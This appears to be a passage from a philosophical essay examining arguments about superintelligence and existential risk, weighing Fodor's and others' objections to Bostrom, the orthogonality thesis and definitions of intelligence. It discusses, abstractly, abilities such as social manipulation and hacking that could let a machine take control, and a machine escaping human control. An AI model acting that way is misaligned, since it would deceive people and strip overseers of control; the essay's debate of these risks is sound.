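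A commenter replied that several abilities could reinforce one another. Suppose a machine scores 100 at programming and 50 at chip design, and each year each score rises by a tenth of the other. After one year the scores are 105 and 60, and after twenty years both are just over 500 and growing by about 10 per cent a year. Growth can therefore be exponential even if intelligence is not a single quantity. Fodor answered that abilities might also hold one another back, and that Bostrom had not considered how dozens of them would interact. Fodor's phrase "highly unlikely" is too strong, but he is right that the equation alone is no reason to expect rapid growth.

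The superpowers are six abilities that Bostrom thinks could help a machine take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Broad ability includes most of them almost by definition, but planning skill does not, because someone can be good at planning and bad at persuading people. Bostrom's partial answer is that a system able to learn has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". A good planner could plan to learn persuasion, for example, but the plan would work only if the machine learned well enough and could get enough practice.

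*Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's book, raises a similar doubt about his argument from human history. Bostrom infers from the success of our slightly better brains that a much more intelligent machine would be extremely powerful. The notes ask why the crucial improvement should have been in general intelligence and not specifically in storing and communicating information. If better communication made the difference, human success is weaker evidence about what a better planner could achieve.

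Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent with broad human ability would have an absurd goal, such as wanting only paperclips, because that ability includes pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and examining one's own desires. A commenter pointed to high-functioning sociopaths, who perform well at most human tasks but care very little about others. Another imagined a paperclip machine that answers moral questions by simulating several clever humans and reporting what they say. Fodor replied that the simulated people would be separate agents with their own goals, so the ability would not belong to the machine. This distinction matters less if we judge a system by what it can do as a whole.

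More importantly, Fodor accepts that a machine with all these abilities might still have goals opposed to human values. He doubts only that those goals would be as narrow as making paperclips. But the argument for danger doesn't depend on a narrow goal, since a machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with beautiful mathematics could leave just as little room for people.

### A definition fixed in advance

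A writer can avoid equivocation by choosing one meaning of intelligence and keeping to it. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon define intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient optimisation across domains. An agent optimises by steering the world towards outcomes it prefers, and does so efficiently if it uses few resources. The definition doesn't mention IQ, consciousness or resemblance to humans.

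Removing these associations can change how a claim sounds. Armstrong notes that it seems plausible for all rational beings designed by humans to follow the same morality, but ridiculous for all "superefficient algorithms" to accomplish the same task. A critic can fairly answer that the new wording sounds ridiculous partly because it leaves out the disputed ability, which is the ability to reflect.

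Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition also leaves out whether an agent would keep its preferences after thinking about them. Since optimisation can serve any preferences, the orthogonality thesis becomes almost true by definition. Müller and Cannon could then ask whether the machines people build will have stable preferences, which can't be settled by definition.

The definition also does not fit a system that has no preferences of its own. An oracle that only answers questions, or Drexler's pool of problem-solving resources, might outperform people in virtually every domain without steering the world towards anything.

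Including efficiency in the definition of intelligence causes another difficulty. If two machines are equally good at military strategy, but one runs on a laptop and the other on a warehouse full of computers, the laptop machine is more intelligent by this definition. Yet the other might be just as hard to defeat. The singularity claim depends on how much a machine can achieve, and a very inefficient machine could achieve a great deal.

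### Repairing the argument

These problems lie more in particular arguments than in the concept of superintelligence. The argument about feathers does not show that "light" is meaningless, and Bostrom's performance-based definition keeps its meaning even if he sometimes uses "intelligence" in other ways.

The argument for existential risk can also keep to that meaning throughout. People may build a machine that far outperforms them in nearly every domain, including strategy and persuasion. Such a machine could still have goals that people couldn't live with. If it did, people might be unable to stop it, so building it would put them at risk. In this version the machine could escape control, whereas in Müller and Cannon's reconstruction it would. A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* pointed out that most people who worry about the risk believe only that it could.

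The repaired argument does not equivocate, but it establishes less than many of its proponents want. It does not imply that the machine would arrive suddenly, that its goals would be absurd or that disaster is likely. Those conclusions require evidence about how fast AI systems improve and how training shapes their goals.
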